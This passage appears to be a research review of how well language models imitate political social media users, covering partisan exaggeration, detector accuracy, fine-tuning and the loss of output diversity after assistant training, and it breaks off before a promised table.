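In a journal article published in January 2026, Nudo and colleagues took their users from a public collection of posts about the 2024 US presidential election. They chose people with at least 50 earlier tweets in the collection and compared the models' replies with 3,893 real replies to the same tweets, about three per user.

The study tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google, Mistral models with 123 billion and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3 and a small version of DeepSeek V2.

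In one condition, the model received only a leaning score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In the other, it received the user's profile and 30 past tweets, but no score. Both prompts asked for a reply of at most 100 characters.

The leaning score came from a classifier that labels a message as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0). The researchers averaged these labels over 50 of each user's tweets. They counted users above 0.25 as Republicans, users below −0.25 as Democrats and the rest as neutral. The same classifier then labelled the real and synthetic replies.

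In one example, someone tweeted that non-voters and anti-Biden protest voters were putting democracy at risk. The real user replied that the tweet's author should think before voting for Biden. Gemma 3, which had been given the user's past tweets, generated a reply that began with "Exactly!" and then attacked the radical left and "Sleepy Joe". The reply supported the user's party but also seemed to agree with a tweet from the other side.

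### How the consistency measure works

Nudo and colleagues measure how often replies fit the user's politics with a score they call ideological consistency. Let C be the user's group (+1, 0 or −1) and s the label of one reply. The loss for that reply is

loss = |C − s| / 2,

and ideological consistency is 1 minus the average loss. For a Republican user, a pro-Republican reply has a loss of 0, a neutral one 0.5 and a pro-Democratic one 1.

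A model should match the real users' score rather than get the highest score possible, because real people don't support their own side in every reply. Suppose that 50% of a Republican's replies are pro-Republican, 40% are neutral and 10% are pro-Democratic. The average loss is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, so the person's consistency is 0.7. A perfect copy would also score 0.7, whereas a model that praised Republicans every time would score 1.

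For neutral users, the score can't fall below 0.5, because they are labeled 0 and no label is more than one step from 0. A model that turned every neutral user into a committed partisan would still get 0.5, so the score understates this error.

### More consistent users, a more partisan population

DeepSeek V3's replies became much more partisan when it was given users' past tweets. When it copied Republican users, the share of its replies that were pro-Republican rose from about 45% when it had only a score for each user's political leaning to 95% with past tweets. When it copied neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. With past tweets, the larger DeepSeek and Mistral models supported the parties of the users they copied more consistently than those users had. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the real users' consistency.

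In the published counts for the whole collection, 20% of the real replies were pro-Democratic, 48% neutral and 32% pro-Republican. The table gives each model's shares in these three categories and their total variation from the real shares (0 would be a perfect match).

| Model | Leaning score only: Dem. / neutral / Rep. | Total variation | Past tweets: Dem. / neutral / Rep. | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
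| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 / 30 / 20% | 0.30 | 42 / 36 / 22% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 | 40 / 38 / 22% | 0.20 | 62 / 18 / 20% | 0.42 |
| Mistral 123B | 22 / 57 / 21% | 0.10 | 61 / 13 / 26% | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 / 27 / 44% | 0.21 | 65 / 7 / 27% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15 / 54 / 31% | 0.06 | 63 / 8 / 29% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V2 (small) | 26 / 44 / 29% | 0.06 | 60 / 13 / 27% | 0.40 |

For five of the six models, adding past tweets made the overall mix of stances much less realistic. A researcher who wants each account to support the same party as the person it copies should still include past tweets, but the resulting population may be more partisan than the real one.

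DeepSeek V3's good match with only a leaning score is partly luck, because its totals were close but it often assigned opinions to the wrong users. It wrote 1,197 pro-Republican replies in that condition, and more than half came from accounts copying neutral or Democratic users. This follows from the results with past tweets, where DeepSeek wrote 1,130 pro-Republican replies, including 95% of its replies for Republican users. Republican users therefore account for at most about 1,190 replies in each condition. With only a leaning score, 45% of the replies for Republican users were pro-Republican, which is at most about 535.

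Every model also produced the wrong majority when given users' past tweets. There were 1.6 real pro-Republican replies for each pro-Democratic one, but the models wrote 1.9 to 3.1 pro-Democratic replies for each pro-Republican one. Nudo and colleagues instead emphasise that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. Both can be true, since a model may exaggerate individual Republicans more while turning more neutral users into Democrats. The counts alone don't explain why the balance shifted. The models may lean towards Democrats, or many users with neutral scores may really have been Democrats.

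*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that past posts help a model imitate an individual. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B predicted the latest reply of each of 650 English-language X users. The study measured the difference in meaning between the predicted and real replies as a cosine distance, where lower is better. The average was 0.615 with no information about the user, 0.513 with a machine-written biography and 0.428 with up to 29 of the user's past replies. But a version fine-tuned on other people's replies reached 0.418 with no information about the user. Past replies may therefore help largely by showing the model what a reply on X looks like, and only partly by showing it what the user thinks.

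### Toxicity, symbols and vocabulary

About 5% of the real replies in the 2024 election study were toxic, which the researchers defined as scoring above 0.6 on Perspective, a widely used classifier. All six models wrote few toxic replies when they were given only a score for the person's political leaning. Toxicity increased when the models were given the person's past tweets, and both Google models exceeded the human rate.

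The researchers also ranked each synthetic reply by toxicity against the 30 past tweets in its prompt. If a reply came from the same distribution as those tweets, it would be more toxic than half of them on average, and more toxic than all 30 about one time in 31. Most models' replies ranked above the middle, and the Google models' replies often ranked at the very top. This comparison doesn't include the real replies, and people may be ruder when they answer an opponent than in their other tweets, so some of the increase could be realistic.

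Emojis and hashtags were much too common in the synthetic replies. About 9% of the real replies contained an emoji and 3% a hashtag. When DeepSeek V3 was given only a leaning score, 26% of its replies contained an emoji, compared with 64% when it was given past tweets. Hashtags appeared in 65% of its replies in both conditions. Past tweets therefore explain much of the excess in emojis but not in hashtags. The published counts for real users contain some errors (they imply that 66 pro-Republican replies contained a total of 49 hashtags), but correcting them wouldn't bring the human hashtag rate anywhere near 65%.

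DeepSeek also overused symbols associated with each party. It used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. The ratios for single hashtags are imprecise because the real replies contained only 97 hashtags in total. A few partisan hashtags, such as #oldmantrump, were slightly rarer in the synthetic replies.

The models' vocabulary seemed richer than real users' in a small sample and poorer in a large one. Nudo and colleagues measured this with

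LogTTR = log(distinct words + 1) / log(total words + 1),

after removing very common words. The models had higher scores than people for a handful of replies and lower scores once there were many. This is what one would expect from a writer who rarely repeats a word within a reply but uses the same words in reply after reply.

Past tweets made the vocabulary of the synthetic replies more realistic. The real pro-Republican replies contained 4,434 distinct words out of 11,550. DeepSeek V3's replies contained 2,793 out of 12,748 when the model was given only a political leaning score, and 3,671 out of 11,782 when it was given past tweets. That is still 17% fewer distinct words than in the real replies, in slightly more text.

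### Could the design have caused the exaggeration?

The past tweets were probably more political than the users themselves. Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the collection, described in *A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse*, by searching X for candidates' names and terms such as "MAGA", "trumptrain" and "voteblue2024". If someone tweets mainly about football, the collection would include only their election tweets, and a model given 30 of those could reasonably infer that the person cares about little else. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that complete histories might have led to different results.

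This can't be the whole explanation, though. The real replies came from the same election collection, and 48% of them were neutral, so a model could have written about the election without taking sides so often.

The 100-character limit also made a close match impossible, because a quarter of the real replies had at least 127 characters. DeepSeek V3 often exceeded the limit. When it was given past tweets, the middle half of its replies ran from 79 to 116 characters, compared with 49 to 127 for real users. A tight limit may also encourage slogans, since it leaves little room for an argument. But the limit was the same with and without past tweets, so it doesn't by itself explain why neutral replies became rarer when the researchers added them.

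The other condition gave the user's politics as a number such as −0.64, which is an odd way to describe a person. The small DeepSeek model once responded by discussing how to build a simulation instead of writing a tweet. A plain sentence about the user's politics might have produced more consistent replies, which would make the improvement from past tweets look smaller.

The most serious doubt concerns the stance labels. They came from the classifier in *Political DEBATE* (Burnham, Kahn and colleagues, 2024), which was trained to judge whether a text supports a given statement, such as "The author of this text supports Trump". The researchers kept only documents on which a GPT-4 model agreed with the original label. This removed many wrong labels, but it probably removed ambiguous texts too, so the classifier may do worse on ordinary tweets than in their tests.

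Replies are often ambiguous without the tweet they answer. In one of Schwager and colleagues' examples, a user replied "LOL" to the news that July had been the hottest month on record. The reply probably expresses scepticism about climate change, but a classifier given only the reply would have to label it neutral. Nudo and colleagues counted a message as neutral if it contained no explicit support for either side, which misses this kind of partisanship. If model-written posts state political views more explicitly than people's posts do, the rule makes real users look more neutral by comparison.

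If only 7.5% of the real replies were truly neutral, the same share as for DeepSeek V3 with past tweets, then 92.5% were partisan. The classifier labelled only 51.8% as partisan, so it would have missed 44% of the real partisan replies and none of DeepSeek's. An error that large seems unlikely, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though a smaller error of this kind is likely.

### GPT-4 in two partisan forums

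Cirulli and colleagues ran their 2016 study in two Reddit forums that each supported a presidential candidate. They had GPT-4 Turbo replace 5,220 comments by 100 users of r/HillaryClinton and 5,488 comments by 387 users of r/The_Donald. The prompt always included the thread up to the missing comment, but the user's history varied:

- In the first experiment, GPT-4 received the real user's comments from 2015.
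- In the second, it received one invented comment that strongly supported the forum's candidate.
- In the third, it received one invented comment that strongly opposed the candidate.
- In a null model, it received no history, so the researchers could see what it wrote from the thread alone.

Without a history, GPT-4 was mostly neutral and opposed the candidate in only 0.6% of comments in the Clinton forum and 1.8% in the Trump forum. Real histories made it more supportive and even less critical. With the invented supporter, more than half of its comments favoured the candidate, but with the invented opponent, fewer than 30% opposed the candidate.

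The third experiment is the best evidence that GPT-4 was reluctant to disagree. In the first, some people who criticised Trump in 2015 may have come to support him by 2016, so a history of criticism doesn't always mean the next comment should be critical, whereas the invented opponent in the third never changed their mind. The researchers used a temperature of 0, which favours the most likely answer, but they got similar results in the first experiment at 0.5 and 1.

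Cirulli and colleagues could hardly tell the synthetic comments from real ones by eye, but the two groups formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional map of an embedding model's output.

Such maps can exaggerate the distance between groups, so a test with a classifier is more convincing. The researchers averaged each user's comments and trained a simple classifier to recognise five groups, one real and four synthetic. It identified about 99% of the real users in both forums. It was less successful at telling the four synthetic groups apart, with an overall accuracy of 79%. Averaging about 52 comments per Clinton user and 14 per Trump user made the task easier, so the 99% figure doesn't apply to single comments.

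Real histories apparently did little to make synthetic users resemble the people they copied. The researchers measured the share of synthetic users that were closer to their real counterparts than a random pairing would be. This share was generally highest when the synthetic users had either a real history or none.

### Are simulated partisans too extreme?

The main difference between the X and Reddit studies is that the models on X took both parties' sides, while GPT-4's users on Reddit were too willing to agree with the forum and mostly took its side. The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because past posts made the models more partisan in both studies.

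Both patterns could arise if models tend to agree with whatever position is most prominent in the prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that a model affirms the views already in a discussion, which strengthens the consensus among like-minded people. In the Reddit forums, most threads began with a post in favour of the candidate, so agreeing with the discussion meant supporting the candidate. On X, the prompt contained 30 tweets by the user and usually far less text by anyone else, so the same tendency could lead a model to repeat the user's politics. Gemma 3's "Exactly!", followed by an attack on Biden, seems to agree with both the discussion and the user's politics. Neither study varied the user's history and the surrounding discussion separately, so this explanation remains untested.

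The choice of model probably matters too. Less than 1% of GPT-4's Reddit comments counted as violent, even though the researchers' example of violent language was a crude insult without any threat. But the Google models' X posts were toxic more often than real users' posts. Neither study tested the other's models, so it isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the platform.

How extreme a simulated partisan seems also depends on the question and on which facts the prompt states. Michailidis and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini personas based on real survey respondents to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The personas' ratings of the two parties were about 15 points further apart than the respondents' ratings. When the researchers removed statements about whom the person loves or hates from the prompts, the gap matched the survey.

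The same change had no effect on how the personas judged people in the other party. Every simulated Democrat still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. These judgements softened only after the researchers also removed the statement of party identity, and by then the personas' ratings of the parties were less polarised than those of the real respondents.

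## Which techniques bring synthetic posts closer to observed ones?

Showing a model a user's real posts improves realism more reliably than describing the user. Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning helps, and they tested different kinds of models from different starting points. In the most detailed comparison, the Computational Turing Test (November 2025), Pagan and colleagues replaced human judges with a trained classifier and measures of meaning, style and topic.

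### The Computational Turing Test

Pagan and colleagues had language models reply to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. For comparison, they took 20 real replies from each of 250 X users and 492 r/politics users. The 59 Bluesky "users" were clusters of similar accounts, so the Bluesky results show how well a model imitates a group rather than a person.

The nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. Four, including the 70B model, were base models, and the other five had further training as assistants or reasoners.

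For each model and prompt, the researchers trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of real and synthetic replies, then tested it on replies not used in training. The table shows how its accuracy changed as they added each technique.

| Technique added | Change in detector accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user's persona | Almost none, or slightly higher |
| Ten of the user's past replies | About 2–6 points lower |
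| Related earlier posts by the user | About 2–10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning | Lower for some models, much higher for others |
| Choosing the most human-like of 20 candidates | Usually 5–10 points lower |

With persona prompts, detector accuracy was at least 85% on every platform. With the best combination of prompts and training, it was roughly 75–85% for the base models. The range in the paper's introduction and discussion is 70–80%, possibly because it includes the choice among 20 candidates. Even 75% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5 between real and synthetic replies, which is a large difference.

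The prompts may have made detection easier by asking for one-sentence replies, while real users wrote as much as they liked. Word count was among the most useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit, where the detector did better than on X, so the one-sentence instruction may explain part of the difference between platforms.

### Which differences remained

The researchers also trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret, such as punctuation, sentiment and emoji counts. On X, hashtags and emojis were strong clues before calibration but mattered much less afterward. Average word length then became the most useful clue on all three platforms, and toxicity moved into the top three on X and Reddit. The importance scores are relative, so toxicity can rise in the ranking because hashtags have become more realistic, even if the gap in toxicity hasn't grown.

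The comparison of topics and emotions used Empath, a program that counts words in 194 categories such as optimism and aggression. On X, about 15–20 categories commonly differed between synthetic and observed posts before calibration. Calibration reduced that number to seven, and only three models still showed differences. Two of those three, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were among the models whose posts were hardest to detect, so a collection of posts can be hard to detect and still differ from observed posts in topics or emotions.

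Reddit had the most Empath differences and Bluesky the fewest, but this may reflect sample size. The study had 9,840 real replies from Reddit, 5,000 from X and 1,180 from Bluesky, and significance tests can detect smaller differences in larger samples.

### Do human-sounding replies say the wrong thing?

Pagan and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the real person said. They measured closeness in meaning with the cosine similarity between each synthetic reply and the user's actual reply. The table gives the medians, with a range where the paper reports different values in two places.

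| Platform | Persona prompt | Best configuration | Most human-like of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.34–0.36 | 0.26–0.28 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.18–0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The prompts and training that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar to the real ones, though only slightly on X. Choosing the most human-like of 20 candidates caused almost no further loss of similarity, and on Bluesky it increased similarity. The same candidate was both the most human-like and the most similar to the real reply no less often than chance predicts, which suggests that the two goals didn't conflict within each set of candidates.

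The high scores in the last column are also less impressive than they look. Picking the best of 20 replies would raise similarity even if the model were no better at imitating the user, because the best of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The method also requires the real reply, which a researcher simulating a future event doesn't have.

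*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Reddit discussions and chatbot conversations. They rewarded one version for making the same points as the real user, and another for writing replies that a judge model found hard to tell from the real user's. The second version scored higher for human-likeness and about equally well for similarity.

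However, the Reddit part of this result is weak. In one of the published comparisons, the second version's similarity score on Reddit was only about 3%, so it could not fall much. Human judges who saw the second version's Reddit replies next to real ones chose the synthetic reply 50% of the time, compared with 52% for the version trained on similarity. The test covered only 102 users from two forums, r/tifu and r/worldnews.

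Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5's Reddit replies were unusually similar to the real ones, probably because they were long enough to cover more of the real user's points. Their length also made them sound less human. The apparent trade-off between similarity and sounding human may therefore come partly from length, since a short, casual reply can cover fewer of those points.

A low similarity score isn't always a failure, because the same person could have answered in many ways. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) argues that a simulation should reproduce the full range of a person's plausible actions, rather than the one action a researcher observed. Similarity and detector accuracy also don't show whether a collection of posts has the right balance of opinions, so they aren't enough to judge aggregate match. In the study of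 1,186 X users, past tweets made that balance worse for five of six models, although past replies made the writing more realistic.

### Base models and model size

The base models were almost always harder to detect than the instruction-tuned ones, both with persona prompts and after calibration. Results for other kinds of text are mostly similar. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on Reddit, and the base model wrote more varied continuations in every pair. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) covered a wider range of genres and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human variation in style.

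Whether base or instruction-tuned models do better may depend on how divided people are. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models predict human responses, measured the total variation between real and simulated answers. Base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, and instruction-tuned models on questions where most people agreed. That favours base models for contested political topics, although choosing an answer is a different task from writing a post.

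Instruction-tuned models may still be useful for estimating opinion. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes answering as a member of a population from estimating how that population would answer. It cites earlier work in which models described a distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through repeated answers. A researcher could ask an instruction-tuned model to estimate the share of each stance and have a base model write the posts, but these results don't show whether that would work.

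The two kinds of model can also be combined. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* describes a setup in which a base model writes several candidates and an instruction-tuned model chooses among them. The output was almost as varied as the base model's.

Making the model larger has not helped much. In the Computational Turing Test, Llama 3.1 70B was no more human-like than smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B was also tested as a base model, so the comparison of size is fair, but it covers only one model family. In the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B also sounded little more human than the untrained Qwen3-8B.

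Newer results come mainly from simulations of people talking to chatbots, which are only indirect evidence about posts because people write differently to a chatbot than to political opponents. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) measured how far a judge's accuracy at telling real conversations from simulated ones was from chance. The difference was about 42 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 49 for GPT-5.5, which means accuracies of about 92% and 99% if the judge was usually right. The accuracy was 89% for a model with 9 billion parameters trained to simulate users, although Claude Opus 5 scored higher for similarity of writing style. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple classifier separated real users from those simulated by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with 95–97% accuracy.

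### Why do studies disagree about fine-tuning?

*The Computational Turing Test* found that fine-tuning sometimes made replies easier to detect, but in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, published in February 2026, fine-tuning improved the match on every set of features. Münker, Schwager and three other researchers gave Qwen3 8B three earlier exchanges by an X user and had it answer a fourth tweet. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples in each language and repeated the test on 1,000 new examples. The table shows the cosine similarity between real and synthetic collections, where 1 is best.

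| Features compared | English: prompted → fine-tuned | German: prompted → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, style and emotion | 0.841 → 0.896 | 0.791 → 0.805 |
| Grammar and named entities | 0.942 → 0.982 | 0.950 → 0.975 |
| Topic, emotion and sentiment | 0.975 → 0.982 | 0.970 → 0.987 |
| Clusters of similar posts | 0.898 → 0.962 | 0.802 → 0.971 |

The choice of measure is one possible reason for the conflict. The researchers averaged each style, grammar and sentiment feature over a whole collection, so their scores don't measure how much the posts vary.

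But fine-tuned posts were also harder than prompted ones for the study's classifier to identify. The classifier sorted posts into real, prompted and fine-tuned, and with its best set of features, its F1 score in English was 0.64 for fine-tuned posts and 0.80 for prompted ones. These scores come from a three-way test and aren't comparable with BERT's accuracy, but they make it unlikely that the measures explain the whole conflict.

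Differences in data don't offer an obvious explanation either. Both studies used political replies from X, although the Computational Turing Test combined them with data from two other platforms when reporting the effect of fine-tuning. The February study also removed posts with links and the users who replied most often.

The type of model matters more. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* fine-tuned what it calls a "base model", but that model was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 8B. In the Computational Turing Test, fine-tuning was particularly helpful for instruction-tuned models, and the models it made much easier to detect were mostly base models. The two studies therefore largely agree that fine-tuning helps instruction-tuned models.

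The two studies also compared fine-tuning with different baselines. Pagan and colleagues added it to prompts that already contained a persona, ten past replies and related posts, whereas the February study started with only three exchanges. Schwager and colleagues tested how much the starting prompt matters, using the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and English replies. Lower distances are better, and a length ratio of 1 means synthetic replies have the same total length as real ones.

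| Information about the user | Distance in meaning: before → after fine-tuning | Length ratio: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 → 0.418 | 4.42 → 1.00 |
| Biography | 0.513 → 0.407 | 4.91 → 0.94 |
| Past replies | 0.428 → 0.399 | 1.12 → 1.09 |
| Biography and past replies | 0.420 → 0.397 | 1.11 → 0.96 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 0.197 when the prompt contained nothing about the user, but by only 0.023 when it contained both a biography and past replies. The model apparently learns much the same thing from past replies as from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning will probably add little when the prompt already includes them.

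The baseline and the type of model probably explain most of the disagreement, but not why fine-tuning made some base models easier to detect. A base model's writing may already be varied, and fine-tuning may narrow it, but neither study tested this.

### Where fine-tuning falls short

A technique can improve replies on average and still produce individual failures. In one of Schwager and colleagues' examples, someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user replied "Story of my life". The prompted model wrote that the situation was annoying, while the fine-tuned model wrote that the person should be grateful to have a job.

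Fine-tuning was also less useful in other languages. For German, it corrected the length of replies but barely changed their distance in meaning from real ones. For comments on a Luxembourgish news site, it produced about the right length but increased this distance for all three models tested, for example from 0.579 to 0.605 for Llama 3.1.

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, found a similar divide with Llama 3.2 3B. In English, fine-tuning raised the correlation between the sentiment of real and synthetic replies from 0.39 to 0.59. In German it rose from 0.07 to 0.25, but the results varied so much between tests that the improvement is uncertain. The researchers kept only the most active users and removed posts shorter than 32 characters, so their results exclude the brief reactions common on X.

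The English replies from Münker and colleagues' fine-tuned model also overlapped with the real wording much more than those from Schwager and colleagues' did, scoring 0.239 against 0.083 on BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases. Schwager and colleagues tested their model only on users who were absent from the training data. Münker and colleagues describe holding out samples rather than whole users, so their model may have learned some test users' favourite phrases from the training data.

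These three studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because the same core team at Trier University carried them out with similar X data. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) provides some outside support. It fine-tuned four models on Bluesky data, and SimBench scores generally improved, except for a model that was already strong. But SimBench measures how well models predict responses, so higher scores don't show that the models' posts became more realistic.

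### Deciding whether to reply

A simulation can produce realistic replies but too many of them. Münker and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether a user would answer a given tweet. On a test with equal numbers of answered and ignored tweets, it was right 97% of the time in English and 71% in German.

Even the English result might not be good enough for a simulation, because real users ignore nearly everything they see. Suppose a user sees 1,000 tweets and answers one. The English classifier wrongly predicted a reply to 2.8% of ignored tweets, so the simulated user would write about 28 replies that the real user didn't. The researchers also counted every tweet without a recorded reply as ignored, although the user may never have seen it.

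### Hashtags, names and topics across a collection

Improving each post separately doesn't guarantee that the posts fit together as a discussion. On a real platform, people copy hashtags from one another and argue about the same politicians. A model that writes each batch from a few examples has no access to what it wrote in the other batches.

In 2024, Tari and colleagues noticed this problem in their GPT-3.5 imitations of midterm-election and influencer posts. The synthetic posts covered many of the real topics, but the researchers concluded that hashtags and mentions of other users recurred too rarely. The difference was clearest on YouTube, where 1,000 real video descriptions mentioned only 82 different users, about 12 times each. The synthetic descriptions contained few mentions and almost never mentioned the same user twice.

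The evidence is weaker for political posts. Each distinct hashtag appeared 1.23 times on average in real election tweets and 1.29 times in one of the synthetic collections. The synthetic tweets contained more hashtags overall, which creates more chances for repetition, but these numbers don't show that synthetic tweets lack repetition. The real sample may also understate repetition, because a random 1,000 tweets from a large collection will miss most uses of a hashtag.

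Mentions were more clearly wrong in the election data, where real tweets averaged about one each and synthetic tweets averaged 0.54. The synthetic tweets were also more often classed as positive in tone (57%, compared with 32% of the real ones).

In 2025, Tari and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tested a new method of choosing examples, which grouped real posts by topic and drew examples on the same topic from several platforms. Neither the new method nor the older one was consistently better.

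With the older method, the newer models varied in emoji use. GPT-4o's election tweets contained an average of 1.25 emojis and Gemini's 0.15, compared with 0.39 in the real tweets. All three models used slightly too few mentions, averaging 0.57 to 0.63 per tweet, compared with 0.72 in the real tweets.

With the topic-based method, the models still wrote about the election, but the most prominent issues differed from those in the real posts. Abortion and the war in Ukraine were among the five largest topics in the real sample, but neither was in the top five for any model. Neutral posts made up 34% of the real sample and between 16% and 20% of the synthetic ones.

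Recurring names are better evidence than hashtags that the synthetic political posts lacked shared reference points. The researchers counted how often posts mentioned 169 people, places and organisations that appeared in both the real and synthetic data. With the older method, real tweets had 737 links between a post and a name, compared with 608 for Gemini, 510 for Claude and 372 for GPT-4o.

They also report that the models matched rare names better than common ones. This is partly because they measured error as the absolute difference in mentions, and a name that appears 100 times can be off by far more than one that appears twice.

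### Training on whole distributions

Most training methods compare a model's response with one person's response, which can reward a model for leaving out minority views. Suppose 60% of a group attacks a candidate, 40% praises her, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two sides. A model that always attacks her gets 60% of stances right, while one that attacks her 60% of the time and praises her otherwise gets only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% right.

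Rewarding the model for matching the group is harder, because a distribution can't be judged from a single response. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (November 2026) describes how to turn the difference between simulated and real survey frequencies into a reward for each response. In the example, if 80% of the simulated responses were attacks, such a reward could favour praise until the share of attacks fell to 60%. Researchers can combine this reward with one for individual accuracy, so that the model doesn't produce the right mix of opinions but assign them to the wrong people.

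Another approach is to train on whole groups of responses. For *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), researchers had only published averages for many of the experiments they wanted to use. They collected answers from several language models, edited them until each artificial group matched the published statistics, and trained their own model, Chiron, on these groups. Across 63 experiments, the artificial groups' effect sizes differed from the published ones by an average of only 0.012 in Cohen's d. This figure describes the training data and doesn't show how accurately Chiron predicts a new experiment.

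Both projects deal with survey or experimental responses, which usually come from a fixed set of options. Because posts are open-ended, a researcher would have to decide which distributions to match. A model trained to reproduce the right mix of stances could still get the tone, length or vocabulary wrong.

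## Why do synthetic posts distort political discussion?

Gunjan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's posts were too similar in tone for most of the events they studied, while Nudo and colleagues found that models imitating X users took sides too often. Models tend to write whatever is most typical of the person or situation in the prompt, which can cause both errors. Their posts cluster around one average if the prompt describes nobody in particular. A prompt that describes a Republican leads them to write like a stereotypical Republican, who is more partisan than most real Republicans.

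### How one tendency produces opposite errors

The variance of a collection of posts has two parts. One is the average variance within groups, such as parties, and the other is the variance between the groups' averages. If w is a group's share of the posts, σ² its variance, m its average and M the overall average, then

total variance = Σ w σ² + Σ w (m − M)².

Suppose a public is split into two equal camps, and a program scores each post from −1 (strongly against a bill) to +1 (strongly for it). A researcher simulates this public twice, first with a generic prompt and then with partisan personas.

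| Collection | Group averages | SD within groups | Variance within | Variance between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Generic prompt | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Partisan personas | −0.8 and +0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The generic prompt produces about a quarter of the real variance because the two camps have disappeared. The personas produce almost twice the real variance, even though members of each camp are far more alike than in reality. If the camps were centered at about −0.57 and +0.57 with the same narrow spread, the total variance would match the real total, but the distance between the camps and the spread within each would still be wrong. A variance ratio of 1 is therefore weak evidence of a match unless a researcher also checks each camp separately.

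In the study of X users, DeepSeek V3's replies were slightly too uniform with one prompt and much too polarised with another. The published shares imply a variance of 0.51 for the real replies if pro-Democratic, neutral and pro-Republican replies are scored −1, 0 and +1. DeepSeek's replies had a variance of 0.43 when it received only a leaning score and 0.80 when it received past tweets. The model and the users were the same, so changing the prompt was enough to cause this difference.

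In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured the gap between parties and the variation within them separately, although for survey answers rather than posts. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The standard deviation within parties was 41–91% of the human level.

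The most extreme results came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest kind of model Bang and colleagues tested and the only closed one. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in its answers as in people's, so if party explained 10% of the variation among people, it would explain 76% in the simulation. But they tested GPT-6.1-Sol on only one survey, and it answered all the questions for each persona at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another.

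### Does training as an assistant make answers more typical?

The best-tested explanation for lost variety is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Part of this training uses people's rankings of competing responses, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people rank familiar text too highly. They write the reward for a response as

reward = quality + α log p,

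where p is the probability that the base model gives to the response, and α measures how much raters favour typical text. Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution under that penalty multiplies each p by exp(reward / β). Substituting the reward gives

new probability ∝ p^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α / β.

Among equally good responses, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so the minority view becomes rarer even though no rater objected to it. Suppose a base model would attack a candidate 60% of the time and praise her 40% of the time, and raters consider both posts equally good. If γ is 3, attacks rise to 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%. If γ is 5, they rise to 88%.

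To test whether α is above zero, the researchers examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. In these pairs, the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used.

This shows that the bias exists in one dataset, but not that it causes most of the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of training for Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example responses and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss happened before the model had learned from any rankings, so a bias in the rankings can't explain that part.

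Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the choice of examples also matters. They compared versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

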